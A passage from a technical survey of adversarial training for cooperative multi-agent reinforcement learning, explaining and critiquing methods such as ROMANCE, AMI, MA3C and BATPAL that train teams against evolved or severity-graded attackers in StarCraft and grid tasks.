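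The theorem guarantees only that, with the fixed rule, no other choice of victims and moments does more harm. An attacker that picked different moves might do more, for two reasons. A value estimate for one action assumes that the unit goes back to playing well afterwards, so the rule ranks single mistakes, not sequences of them. Luring teammates away, as the corrupted StarCraft unit did in Lin and colleagues' experiment, takes many moves that only work together. The estimates are also least reliable for actions the team has rarely tried, and taking the minimum favours actions whose values the network underestimates.

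The rule also needs the team's value estimates, which the designer has during training but an intruder usually would not. Andam and colleagues, in their work on black-box attacks, compare eight earlier attacks, five of which require access to the policy itself. A team trained with MAPPO has no separate value for each action, so it would need another rule, such as forcing the action its policy is least likely to choose. Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE only with QMIX and two other value-based algorithms, and they list the dependence on a fixed rule as something to improve in future work.

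### Why a limited budget tempts the attacker to spend early

The attacker's state includes $k$, so it can in principle learn to save attacks for later. However, it is difficult to collect the experience it needs to learn this.

At the start of training, the attacker chooses more or less at random. If it picks evenly among its six options, it attacks on five steps out of six and uses up a budget of eight attacks in about ten steps. In a battle of 60 steps, it would almost never reach the main fight with attacks left, so it would gather almost no data on the attacks most worth saving. Its early attacks do some damage, though, so it learns to repeat them.

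Pang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization*, describe the same problem for a pilot with few missiles, who fires them at random before the enemy is in a good position. Their remedy is a reference distribution, which gives each action a default probability, and a penalty for straying from it. They estimate the reference by restricting one action at a time for a number of episodes and measuring the reward. Yuan and colleagues use the same kind of penalty but set the reference by hand: a total probability $\delta$ for attacking, divided equally among the units, and $1 - \delta$ for waiting. The attacker then maximises

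$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\bar R_t - \lambda\, D_{KL}(v(\cdot \mid \bar s_t) \,\|\, p_{ref})\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the selector's probabilities are from the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that distance. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$v(\bar a \mid \bar s) = \frac{p_{ref}(\bar a)\, \exp\big(\bar Q(\bar s, \bar a)/\lambda\big)}{Z(\bar s)}.$$

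Here $\bar Q(\bar s, \bar a)$ is the attacker's estimate of its return from choosing $\bar a$, and $Z(\bar s)$ scales the probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of each option is therefore proportional to its reference probability times an exponential of its value.

### The penalty in numbers

Yuan and colleagues use $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.04$. With five units, each unit has a reference probability of $0.05 / 5 = 0.01$, and waiting has 0.95. For a particular unit $i$, the formula gives

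$$\frac{v(i)}{v(\text{wait})} = \frac{0.01}{0.95} \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar Q_i - \bar Q_{\text{wait}}}{0.04}\right).$$

This ratio exceeds 1 when $\bar Q_i - \bar Q_{\text{wait}} > 0.04 \ln 95 \approx 0.18$, so the attacker is more likely to attack a given unit than to wait only if attacking yields at least about 0.18 more return than waiting.

The next table shows how sharply the attacker's choice changes around that point, assuming that attacking any of the other four units is worth the same as waiting.

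| Extra return from attacking one unit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of attacking it | 1% | 11% | 48% | 60% | 95% |

An attacker that values all its options equally attacks on 5% of steps, or about three times in 60 steps. It therefore still has most of its budget when the main fight begins, which solves the problem of missing experience. Small errors in the value estimates, which are common early in training, rarely trigger an attack.

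The extra return in the table already allows for the cost of having one attack fewer later, because spending an attack moves the attacker to a state with a smaller $k$. The 0.18 is a margin on top of that. It also carries over into how the attacker values the future, through the target that its network learns to predict:

$$y = \bar r + \gamma \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\bar a' \sim p_{ref}}\big[\exp(\bar Q(\bar s', \bar a')/\lambda)\big].$$

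If the best attack in the next state is worth 0.30 more than waiting, the attacker values the opportunity at only about 0.12 more.

Whether 0.18 is a high hurdle depends on the scale of the rewards. It would be negligible on SMAC's raw scale, where a win brings 200 points. SMAC's default settings shrink the rewards to a maximum return of 20, so 0.18 is just under 1% of the maximum. Anyone who moves the method to a task with different rewards therefore has to reset $\lambda$. The hurdle also grows slowly with team size, from about 0.16 with three units to 0.21 with the ten on MMM, because more units share the same $\delta$.

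The penalty also makes the attacker pass up attacks that would do only a little harm, and its choices stay partly random when two options are close in value. So it is no longer strictly the worst attacker the budget allows.

Yuan and colleagues trained attackers with and without the penalty on six maps and compared the five best from each run. Those trained with the penalty did more damage on every map. Plots of attack timing on two maps show that they spread their attacks through the battle, while attackers trained without the penalty tended to use theirs up at the start.

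This is decent evidence that patience makes attackers stronger, but ROMANCE's full evolutionary search produced both groups of attackers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect on one attacker trained alone. It also measures the attackers and not the teams that later train against them, so it doesn't show how much extra protection the penalty gives those teams.

### Attackers that learn their own moves

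*SAJA* (2025) divides attacks on actions into those that alter what an agent does and those that add a hostile agent to the environment. ROMANCE alters actions. The natural way to model a hijacked teammate is with an attacker that controls one unit throughout and learns every move by reinforcement learning.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, use PPO to train such an attacker against frozen MAPPO teams. Their method, AMI, needs no access to the team's weights. The attacker uses the full state and its reward during training, but afterwards it acts only on what its own unit has seen. In StarCraft, the reward rises with the team's losses and falls with the enemy's, so the attacker is rewarded as soon as a teammate gets hurt. The negative of SMAC's own reward would not do this, because SMAC's reward ignores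 the team's losses.

Learning the moves from scratch takes a lot of training. On 2s3z, the attacker would choose among up to 11 actions on every step, with no advance information about which are harmful. PPO needs new battles after each update, whereas the kind of Q-learning ROMANCE uses can reuse old ones. An attacker trained this way also tends to learn only modest sabotage. Li and colleagues ran tests with ten small robots that had learned to gather in one place. Attackers trained by earlier methods drove away, and the other robots gathered as usual.

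AMI adds a bonus for steering the teammates, which works in three steps:

1. A network learns to predict what each healthy teammate will do next, given the state and everyone's current actions.
2. A second reinforcement-learning agent, the oracle, sees the full state and proposes an action for each teammate that would hurt the team most in the long run. It helps only during training.
3. The attacker earns extra reward when the predicted behaviour of its teammates moves closer to the oracle's proposals.

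A simpler bonus would be the mutual information between the attacker's action and a teammate's next one, which is high when knowing one helps predict the other. Li and colleagues argue that this backfires, because the attacker can raise it by fitting its actions to what the teammates were going to do anyway. They therefore average their predictions of the teammate's action over all the actions the attacker might take, so that only a shift in the teammates' behaviour counts. On a simulated running robot with a separate agent for each of six joints, an attacker with the mutual information bonus did worse than one with no bonus.

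With the full method, the attacking robot lured a teammate into gathering with it instead of with the main group. In a StarCraft battle of ten Marines against eleven, the attacker split the team so that some Marines met the enemy while others were still on their way, and the survivors scattered their fire over different targets. AMI did more damage than the competing methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. But most of those methods came from two-player games and had to be adapted, so the result is stronger evidence that the bonus helps than that AMI is the worst possible attack.

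This kind of attacker can find long deceptions that ROMANCE's rule would miss, and it doesn't need access to the team's value estimates. But it cannot choose which agent to attack or when. Li and colleagues always assigned it the first agent, even if another would have been a more damaging choice. Some newer designs learn their attacks and also choose their victims. The AdapAM method in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) learns which agent matters most and which harmful action to push it towards, then distorts what that agent sees to bring about that action.

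Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared the two designs under the same budget, so it is unknown how much less damage an attacker does when it follows the fixed rule instead of learning its own moves. ROMANCE's attacker is easier to train and suits threats that consist of occasional wrong commands, but modeling a captured teammate requires an attacker that learns its own moves.

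### Signs of an undertrained attacker

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) showed that a badly tuned attacker can easily make a defence look robust. They trained one type of attacker with 432 settings against each of six defences for simulated robots. Few of the strongest 5% of settings against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another.

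The choice of attack method also matters. A walking robot called Walker2d, trained with a defence called PA-ATLA, still earned a reward of 4,701 against the strongest of 600 attackers of one kind, but only 1,624 against the strongest of 432 attackers of another. Testing it against only the first kind would have made it look almost three times as robust.

Andam and colleagues studied single robots with distorted observations, so applying this to teams is an inference. It is a worrying one for alternating training, where the team becomes a new defence in every generation and settings that once produced a strong attacker may stop doing so. Checking as thoroughly as they did took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment, too much to repeat every generation, but some warning signs are cheap to look for:

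- **The team's return is still falling when the attacker's training stops.** The attacker was still improving.
- **The attacker does little better than random interference.** On 2s3z, Yuan and colleagues' plain QMIX team won 79% of battles under random attacks and 27% against their evolved attackers, so training can make a large difference.
- **The budget runs out in the first few steps, or attacks go unused in battles that the team wins.** Unused attacks can mean that $\lambda$ is too high for the scale of the rewards.
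- **A larger budget does no more harm.** An attacker with ten changes could copy one with eight, so if it does worse, the training is at fault.
- **A hijacked unit wanders off and its teammates carry on as before.** The attacker has learned to remove one unit but not to disrupt the rest.
- **A new attacker with another random start or different settings does clearly more damage to the same frozen team.** This is the most direct check. Yuan and colleagues have released trained teams and attackers for 2s3z, so a researcher can try it there without training a team first.

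## Building a varied population by evolutionary search

A team that trains against only one attacker can overfit to it and do poorly against others. Yuan and colleagues saw signs of this on 1c3s5z, a map where the team has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots. A team trained with RARL, which uses a single attacker, won 35% of battles there against unfamiliar attackers, the same as QMIX with no adversarial training. They suspect that teams with many kinds of unit overfit most easily to one type of attacker.

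Training several attackers from different random starting weights, as RAP does, tends to produce similar attackers, because they all train against the same frozen team for the same reward. If the Medivac is the weak point of a team on MMM, every attacker that trains long enough will find it, although some get stuck on different second-best plans along the way. A population of near-copies takes as much compute to train as a varied one, but the team learns little more from it than from a single attacker.

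### Five ways to produce attackers

Yuan and colleagues compared the attackers from five methods:

- Random choice, which attacks a random team member.
- Single alternation, which trains one attacker in turn with the team, as RARL does.
- A plain population, which trains several attackers from random starts with nothing to keep them apart, as RAP does.
- ROMANCE's evolutionary search without the penalty that teaches attackers to save their attacks.
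- The full evolutionary search.

The full search produced the most harmful attackers on all six maps. On 3m, where three Marines fight three Marines, every method that trains several attackers beat single alternation and random choice. The plain population was the weakest of these three methods.

The researchers' scoring favours methods that produce several attackers. For these methods, they averaged the five best attackers from each run, but a run of single alternation produces only one. The five best of a large group will look strong even if the typical member is no better than an attacker trained alone, so part of the lead over single alternation comes from selecting the best attackers. This selection may also favour evolution over the plain population if evolution leaves more attackers to choose from.

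The researchers also plotted the behaviour of the attackers on 3m using t-SNE, which places items with similar descriptions close together. The plain population's attackers gathered in a few small areas, and few of them were strong. The evolved attackers spread widely, and strong ones appeared in many places. This fits the expectation that random starts alone give little variety. But t-SNE reliably shows only which points are neighbours, and cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters can change with its settings. The plot also covers only one small map, on which the attacker has just four options at each step.

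### Rewarding attackers for being different

ROMANCE adds a term to the attackers' training that grows as their choices diverge. At a state $\bar s = (s, k)$, where $k$ is the number of attacks left, attacker $j$ has a probability $v^j(\cdot \mid \bar s)$ for each option: one per unit, plus waiting. Let $\bar v$ be the average of these probabilities over the $n_p$ attackers in the population. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average distance of the attackers from $\bar v$:

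$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n_p} \sum_{j=1}^{n_p} D_{KL}\big(v^j(\cdot \mid \bar s) \,\|\, \bar v(\cdot \mid \bar s)\big).$$

The divergence is 0 when all the attackers have the same probabilities. It reaches its maximum, $\ln n_p$ (about 0.69 for two attackers), when each attacker is certain to do something that none of the others would do. The table gives the divergence for three made-up pairs.

| Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Divergence |
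|---|---|---|
| Stalker 90%, wait 10% | Stalker 90%, wait 10% | 0 |
| Stalker 90%, wait 10% | Zealot 90%, wait 10% | 0.62 |
| Stalker 90%, wait 10% | Wait 100% | 0.53 |

Disagreeing about when to attack therefore counts almost as much as disagreeing about whom to attack.

ROMANCE averages the divergence only over attacked states, where at least one attacker in the population had attacks left and chose to use one. This matters because the attackers spend most of a battle waiting. In a 60-step battle with a budget of eight attacks each, two attackers would together attack on 8 to 16 steps and both wait on the rest. Averaging over the whole battle would make their divergence four to eight times smaller than it is on the attacked steps.

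The full loss for the population is

$$L_{adv} = \bar L_{opt} - \alpha L_{div}.$$

Here $\bar L_{opt}$ is the error in the attackers' value estimates, averaged over the population, $L_{div}$ is the averaged divergence, and $\alpha$ is the diversity weight. The two terms can conflict because an attacker's action probabilities are computed directly from its value estimates. Training can therefore only make two attackers behave differently by shifting those estimates, which may make them less accurate. The shift can be small, though, because a slightly higher estimate for attacking is enough to make an attacker attack instead of wait.

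The divergence compares attackers' choices, which do not always reflect what happens to the team. Two attackers that target different Zealots standing side by side on 2s3z count as very different, even if the battles go the same way. The term also cannot produce new kinds of sabotage, because a fixed rule sets the victim's move and attackers can differ only in whom they attack and when. In a related criticism, Lee and colleagues argue that ROMANCE and similar methods may miss attacks that break the way agents influence one another, because their attacks aim to lower estimated value.

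### The archive, step by step

The diversity term acts only on the current population, while the archive preserves variety from earlier generations. The idea of an archive comes from quality-diversity algorithms, a family of evolutionary methods that collect solutions that are both good and different from one another. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe the usual evolutionary loop as choosing parents, varying them to make offspring, and choosing which candidates survive. With ROMANCE's default settings on 2s3z, a population of four and an archive of 15, one generation does this as follows:

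1. Each stored attacker has a quality score, which is its expected discounted return against the team, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R_t]$. The score is high when the team does badly.
2. The algorithm selects four attackers from the archive on the basis of their scores.
3. The four attackers play against the frozen team and train on the loss $L_{adv}$. This training takes the place of mutation.
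4. After the team has had its own turn to train, the algorithm measures the distance between each newly trained attacker and every attacker in the archive. The distance is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the states that either of the two attacked.
5. If even the nearest stored attacker is at least a threshold distance away, the newcomer enters the archive. If not, the algorithm keeps either the newcomer or its nearest neighbour, at random.
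6. If the archive now holds more than 15 attackers, the algorithm deletes the oldest.

Step 3 uses gradient training, which is unusual for an evolutionary method. Ordinary mutation makes random changes and relies on selection to find the few that help, which is slow when a candidate is a neural network with hundreds of weights or more. Gradient training changes all the weights in a useful direction at once. Dong and colleagues call the combination of evolutionary search with this kind of local improvement memetic computing. But gradient training also pulls attackers towards the same best plan, which the diversity term and the distance test both counteract.

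### A worked update

In this example with invented numbers, an archive has room for three attackers and a threshold of 0.20. The team's return lies between 0 and 20, and a lower return means a stronger attacker. Two new attackers arrive, D and E. D holds the team to a return of 14 and E to 10, and the distance between them is 0.40.

| Stored attacker | Team's return against it | Distance to D | Distance to E |
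|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 8 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| B | 12 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| C (newest) | 13 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The algorithm considers the new attackers one at a time. D's nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 0.31, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm adds D to the archive. The archive now holds four attackers, one over the limit, so the algorithm deletes the oldest, A.

E's nearest neighbour is B, at 0.09. They are near-duplicates, so the algorithm keeps one of them at random. The archive then contains C, D and either B or E.

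Both outcomes are worse than the starting point. The strongest attacker used to hold the team to 8 but now holds it only to 10 or 12, and the average return has risen from 11 to 12.3 or 13. The algorithm dropped its best attacker, A, to make room for its worst, D. It also had an even chance of discarding E in favour of the weaker B.

### When to throw an attacker away

Neither rule depends on an attacker's strength, although the algorithm already needs a score for every stored attacker to choose parents. Other methods do use strength. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which evolves attackers and defenders for code security, removes the member with the lowest combined score for match results and difference from its peers, and exempts its best members from removal. MAP-Elites, a standard quality-diversity algorithm, divides the possible behaviours into cells and stores high-performing solutions in each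 cell, as *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) explains. A strong solution is normally replaced only by a better one of the same kind.

Deleting the oldest attackers does have some merit, however. MAP-Elites works best on a task that stays the same, and ROMANCE's team changes in every generation. An attacker's score against an earlier team may no longer reflect its strength, and replaying every stored attacker against the current team would take many extra battles. Deleting the oldest is a crude way to remove attackers that no longer challenge the team, but it requires none of these battles. A strong attacker is also likely to have been a parent before its deletion, so its descendants may still be in the archive. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that few quality-diversity methods search both sides of a contest,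 because such a process is difficult to keep going. ROMANCE avoids part of the difficulty by evolving only the attackers and training a single team.

The random choice between near-duplicates is harder to justify, because a few battles against the current team would show which attacker is stronger.

The archive can also lose old attackers quickly. If all four newcomers in each generation pass the distance test, its 15 places turn over in about four of the 800 training generations. Near-duplicates slow this turnover because they replace an attacker without pushing out the oldest. Yuan and colleagues did not compare their removal rules with any others, so it is not known whether the rules reduce robustness, or by how much.

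### What the settings change

Yuan and colleagues varied the archive size and the population size one at a time on 2s3z. They tested each team against unseen attackers from separate runs of the same evolutionary search. The figures are win rates in percent over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the battles under attack.

| Archive size | 11 | 13 | 15 (default) | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
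| Unseen attackers | 71.2 ± 12.1 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | 81.6 ± 0.8 | 83.6 ± 3.0 | 78.8 ± 7.4 |
| No attack | 94.0 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 96.8 |

The researchers conclude that a small archive holds too little variety and that a very large one makes it harder to select strong attackers. The first claim is plausible, since the mean rises steadily as the archive size increases from 11 to 17. The evidence for the second is weaker, because it depends on a dip at 19, where the interval (71 to 86) includes the results for both 15 and 17.

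The very narrow interval at 15 stored attackers is probably due to luck, since each setting had only five runs. The spread is about four times larger at 17 and five times larger at 13, and it is hard to see why two more or two fewer attackers would make that much difference.

| Population size | 2 | 3 | 4 (default) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen attackers | 66.2 ± 9.4 | 68.8 ± 12.9 | 81.6 ± 0.8 | 79.2 ± 5.3 | 80.9 ± 1.3 |
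| No attack | 94.7 | 92.6 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 |

Population size has a clearer effect. Going from three attackers to four adds almost 13 points, and going beyond four adds nothing. Teams trained with two or three attackers also did slightly worse when nobody attacked them, though those results varied a lot between runs. Every attacker plays its own battles in each generation, so a population of six needs 50% more battles than a population of four. Four is therefore a sensible choice on 2s3z. A map with ten units of three kinds offers more ways to attack and may need a larger population, but the researchers did not test this.

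Yuan and colleagues tested the diversity weight $\alpha$ on a different map, 3s_vs_3z, where three Stalkers fight three Zealots. The teams did worse with $\alpha$ at 0 or 0.01, and about equally well at 0.1, 1 and 10. So the diversity term helps, and its exact weight hardly matters between 0.1 and 10. They think that the selection and archive rules keep quality and variety in balance even when $\alpha$ is larger than it needs to be.

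None of these experiments removes the archive altogether. The closest is the comparison with their version of RAP, which has a fixed population and the same penalty for hasty attacks but no diversity term, selection or archive. On 2s3z it scored 18 points lower than ROMANCE against the same unseen attackers, and that gap is the combined contribution of the diversity term and the evolutionary search. The $\alpha = 0$ result indicates that the diversity term accounts for some of the benefit, but that result comes from another map, so the two contributions cannot be separated. ROMANCE with a population of two scored 66%, barely above RAP's 64%, so the evolutionary search seems to need a few attackers per generation before it helps.

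### Evolving attackers on messages

In some teams, agents send each other messages, and an intruder may find it easier to corrupt a message than to take over an agent. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MA3C, which evolves a population of attackers that corrupt messages. MA3C shares a lead author and much of its design with ROMANCE.

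In a team of $N$ agents that all talk to each other, there are $N(N-1)$ channels, and the MA3C attacker may disturb every one of them at every step. It adds a perturbation $\xi$ to each message $m$, so the receiver gets $\hat m = m + \xi$. Only the size of each perturbation is limited. On most tasks, the absolute changes to a message must add up to a fixed amount $\epsilon$.

A team of 11 agents has 110 channels, too many for one network to control easily. MA3C therefore splits the attacker into $N$ parts. Each part reads what one agent sees and alters the $N-1$ messages that agent sends. The parts share a single reward, the negative of the team's, so training the attacker is itself a cooperative multi-agent problem. In tests on two tasks, the split attacker did more damage than a single network that controlled every channel, and both did far more than random noise.

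The main improvement on ROMANCE is the way MA3C decides whether two attackers differ. It looks at what happens to the team:

1. The team plays ten episodes under the attacker's interference.
2. A transformer, a network that can focus on the most telling parts of a sequence, turns each episode into a list of numbers. The average over the ten episodes is the attacker's signature.
3. A second network has to predict the team's next state from the signature and the current state. This forces the signature to describe how the team behaves under that attack.
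4. The distance between two attackers is the distance between their signatures.

Two attackers that cause the same collapse by different means would therefore count as alike, while ROMANCE's measure might treat them as very different. Comparing attackers by their effects requires extra episodes for every new attacker and another network to train, whereas ROMANCE only has to run its small victim-selection networks on states it has already recorded.

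MA3C also stores attackers differently. It keeps a population of 20 with no separate archive, and the team meets one of them at random in each episode. In each round of evolution, a random quarter of the attackers train further. If a new attacker is far enough from its nearest neighbour, it enters the population and the oldest leaves, as in ROMANCE. Otherwise, MA3C keeps whichever of the new attacker and its neighbour does more damage. In the worked example above, it would have kept E but still lost A.

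With ten rounds of evolution between the team's turns, up to 50 new attackers compete for 20 places. If most of them pass the distance test, many attackers will be added and removed without ever facing the team.

The researchers tested MA3C on four kinds of task:

- In Hallway, agents start at random places in separate corridors and have to reach a target at the same moment.
- On two StarCraft maps, one unit, the Overseer, finds the enemy, and its teammates have to go there and fight. On one map these are two Roaches, on the other ten Banelings.
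- In Gold Panner, a grid game the researchers designed, only one agent starts near the gold, and the others must learn its location so that all of them can load it together.
- Traffic Junction is the driving game that Mguni and colleagues also used.

For the first three, the teams' agents broadcast everything they observe. After training, the teams faced 20 unfamiliar attackers from a separate MA3C population. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The third column is the same method without its diversity rule, a version that resembles RAP. The fourth is a single attacker supported by a pool of its own past versions.

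| Task | MA3C | No diversity rule | One attacker and its past versions | No adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 91 | 57 | 63 | 9 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 98 | 96 | 88 | 0 |
| Overseer and two Roaches | 67 | 54 | 28 | 26 |
| Overseer and ten Banelings | 62 | 61 | 61 | 57 |
| Gold Panner, four regions | 81 | 68 | 81 | 38 |
| Gold Panner, nine regions | 76 | 71 | 76 | 30 |

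Adversarial training helps a great deal on most of these tasks. The diversity rule also helps, but unevenly. It adds 13 points with the Roaches and in the smaller Gold Panner game, where the runs agreed closely. The 34-point gain in the two-corridor Hallway is less certain, because the standard deviation across runs was 22 points with the rule and 39 without it. On the Baneling map, the attacks barely hurt even an ordinary team, so we can't judge the defences from that row.

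The researchers credit the population for MA3C's advantage over the single attacker, but their figures for Gold Panner do not support this. The single attacker with its past versions ties with MA3C on both versions of the task and beats the population that lacks a diversity rule. The two tied results match to the last digit, including the spread between runs, so one may be a copying error. If they are right, keeping one attacker's past versions can be as useful as 20 varied attackers on some tasks. In Hallway, however, the single attacker's teams succeeded only 52% and 67% of the time when nobody attacked, while MA3C's teams reached 94% and 97%.

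A further test gives better evidence that it is important to measure differences well. The researchers replaced the transformer with a simpler network that averages over the steps of an episode. In the smaller Gold Panner game, success under attack fell from 81% to 73%, closer to the 68% without any diversity rule. In the larger game, it fell from 76% to 70%, and the rule no longer helped.

MA3C is about as sensitive to its settings as ROMANCE. In the smaller Gold Panner game, a population of five did as well as larger ones, which is close to ROMANCE's population of four on 2s3z. A distance threshold of 0.25 worked best. A threshold of zero admits every new attacker, so the diversity rule has no effect, while a high threshold admits only unusual attackers, whether or not they do any harm. Results were also poor when no attackers were trained further and the team faced only the random networks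 in the starting population.

The evolved attackers learned recognisably different tricks. On the Roach map, one left a Roach wandering while its teammate fought alone. Another corrupted the Overseer's messages so that both Roaches went to a place with no enemies. A third made the allies stay silent during the battle.

### Evolutionary attackers since 2023

Dong and colleagues describe ROMANCE as an early example of attackers and defenders that evolve against each other. The later methods they group with it mostly attack language models. *Evo-MARL* (2025), for instance, defends a team of language-model agents and evolves the attack prompts by random mutation and crossover. It does not train the attackers by reinforcement learning, to avoid conflicting training objectives. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) is also designed for such teams, but it does train its attackers by reinforcement learning, after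 a warm-up on known attacks so that they do not start out harmless.

Newer work on the kind of teams that ROMANCE trains has looked for varied attacks without using an archive. Lee and colleagues repeatedly split the team into two groups and attack the connection between them by hiding one group from the other and changing actions so that the groups stop coordinating. A team of eight has 254 possible choices for the group under attack, each giving a different attack.

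Choosing what to hide would normally require a new estimate, for each split, of how strongly the groups influence each other. Lee and colleagues instead score once how much each entry in an agent's observation depends on each teammate's actions. For any new split, they add up the relevant scores and blank the entries with the highest totals. The variety comes from the number of ways to divide a team, so no attacker has to evolve. They report better robustness than earlier methods, but their attack also differs in kind from ROMANCE's, so the result does not show whether random splits are a better source of variety than evolution.

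## Building a population by severity of attack

Every attacker in a ROMANCE or MA3C population is trained to do as much harm as it can, and the diversity rules only vary how the attackers do that harm. Real failures also include milder cases, such as a robot that lags behind or an intruder whose goal has little to do with the team's. A team trained only against attackers that maximize harm may overreact to these cases.

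Kazari and Dán's method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), instead builds its population from attackers that do different amounts of damage. It trains one attacker that does slight harm, one that does close to the worst possible, and others in between, while a single team learns to deal with all of them. The team cannot see an attacker's objective, so Kazari and Dán reason that it could tell two kinds of attacker apart only by playing both with a fixed policy and comparing the rewards. They therefore sort attackers by the rewards a fixed team policy earns against them.

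### Measuring severity

They first train an ordinary team with no attackers and freeze a copy of it as the reference team. Let $V_{max}$ be its expected return when nobody attacks, $V_{min}$ its return when the most harmful attacker controls one unit, and $V_0(\rho)$ its return when attacker $\rho$ does. The severity of $\rho$ is

$$\eta(\rho) = \frac{V_{max} - V_0(\rho)}{V_{max} - V_{min}}.$$

An attacker that changes nothing has severity 0, and the most harmful one has severity 1. On 2s3z, Kazari and Dán use $V_{max} = 15.3$ and $V_{min} = 4$. An attack that lowers the reference team's value from 15.3 to 9.65 therefore has severity $(15.3 - 9.65) / (15.3 - 4) = 0.5$.

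They then divide the scale into $K$ equal levels. ($K$ is not an attack budget here.) An attacker belongs to level $k$ if its severity is above $(k-1)/K$ and at most $k/K$. With four levels, the attack that leaves 9.65 is at the upper end of level 2.

| Level | Severity | Return of the reference team on 2s3z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0, up to 0.25 | 12.475 to 15.3 |
| 2 | above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 9.65 to 12.475 |
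| 3 | above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 6.825 to 9.65 |
| 4 | above 0.75, up to 1 | 4 to 6.825 |

The reference team has to stay frozen because Kazari and Dán measure severity against it. If they used the team in training instead, an attacker could drop from level 4 to level 1 without changing its behaviour, because the team had learned to defend against it.

Severity is the loss an attack causes as a share of the largest possible loss on that map, so the same loss can have different severities on different maps. On MMM, the reference return is 16 and the worst-case return is 10, so an attack that lowers the return by six points has severity 1. The same loss on 2s3z has severity 0.53.

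The scale also depends on a good estimate of the worst case, which requires training an attacker. If the true worst case on 2s3z were a return of 2 instead of 4, attackers that leave a return between 2 and 4 would fall outside every level, and the method would steer its population away from the most dangerous behaviour. The formula allows a different $V_{min}$ for each victim, but Kazari and Dán list a single value per map. On MMM, a hijacked Medivac and a hijacked Marine probably differ in how much harm they can do, so attackers may be unable to reach level 4 with some victims.

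### Keeping an attacker inside its level

The level-2 attacker has to hurt the current team as much as possible while it leaves the reference team with a return between 9.65 and 12.475. Write $V_1(\rho)$ for the current team's return against $\rho$, and $l$ and $h$ for the two limits. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\rho} V_1(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \leq V_0(\rho) \leq h.$$

Safety research often uses constrained reinforcement learning, for example to train a robot to finish a task without using too much power. In that setting, the reward and the constrained quantity come from the same episodes. Here, $V_1$ and $V_0$ come from battles with different teams, so the attacker needs two sets of episodes. Kazari and Dán call this an externally constrained problem.

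They replace the hard limits with a log barrier, a penalty that grows without bound near a limit:

$$\min_{\rho}\; V_1 - \lambda \log(V_0 - l) - \lambda \log(h - V_0).$$

The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla V_1 - \lambda \left(\frac{1}{V_0 - l} - \frac{1}{h - V_0}\right) \nabla V_0.$$

The bracket is zero in the middle of the level, so the barrier doesn't interfere there with training the attacker to do harm. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value for StarCraft, the weight on $\nabla V_0$ is 0.16 when the reference return is half a point from a limit, 0.96 at a tenth of a point and about 10 at a hundredth. The barrier weakens the attack near the lower limit and strengthens it near the upper limit.

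The steepness causes trouble because the algorithm can only estimate $V_0$ by averaging over a batch of battles. If returns have a standard deviation of two points across battles, an average over 25 battles has a standard error of 0.4. The estimate then cannot distinguish an attacker a tenth of a point inside the limit from one well outside it, so the weight on the barrier swings wildly.

Kazari and Dán prove that carefully adapted step sizes and enough battles per update overcome this. Their algorithm then reaches, with high probability, a point where the gradient is close to zero. That point need not be the worst attacker in the level, and the method needs too many battles to be practical. In the experiments they therefore use a variant called EC-PPO, which the proof does not cover. It differs in two ways:

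- It takes the gradient for harming the current team from PPO, which clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. The attacker is then less likely to jump out of its level in a single step.
- If the estimated $V_0$ lies outside the level or very close to a limit, the attacker ignores the current team and only moves back towards the middle.

One iteration on 2s3z, with four levels, runs as follows:

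1. The algorithm draws a type, which is either "no attack" or a pair of victim and level. Five victims and four levels give 21 types, all equally likely in advance.
2. The current team plays a batch of battles. If the type includes a victim, the attacker for that level controls it throughout.
3. In attacked iterations, the same attacker also plays a batch with the reference team.
4. The algorithm updates the team from the first batch and the attacker from both.

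The victims share attacker networks, so four networks cover the 20 attacked types. Only the network for the chosen level learns in each iteration. The team and the attacker update together, whereas ROMANCE freezes one while the other trains.

### Beliefs about teammates

During a battle, a healthy unit on 2s3z does not know which of the 21 types it faces. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each type, and Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to update it as the battle goes on. In an invented example, a Stalker thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain Zealot is corrupted. A healthy Zealot retreats from a fight in 5% of the moments when it could, and one controlled by a severe attacker does so in 60%. After one retreat, the Stalker should raise the chance to 57%, and after a second, to 94%. If the attacker is mild and causes a retreat only 10% of the time, two retreats raise the chance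 to only 31%.

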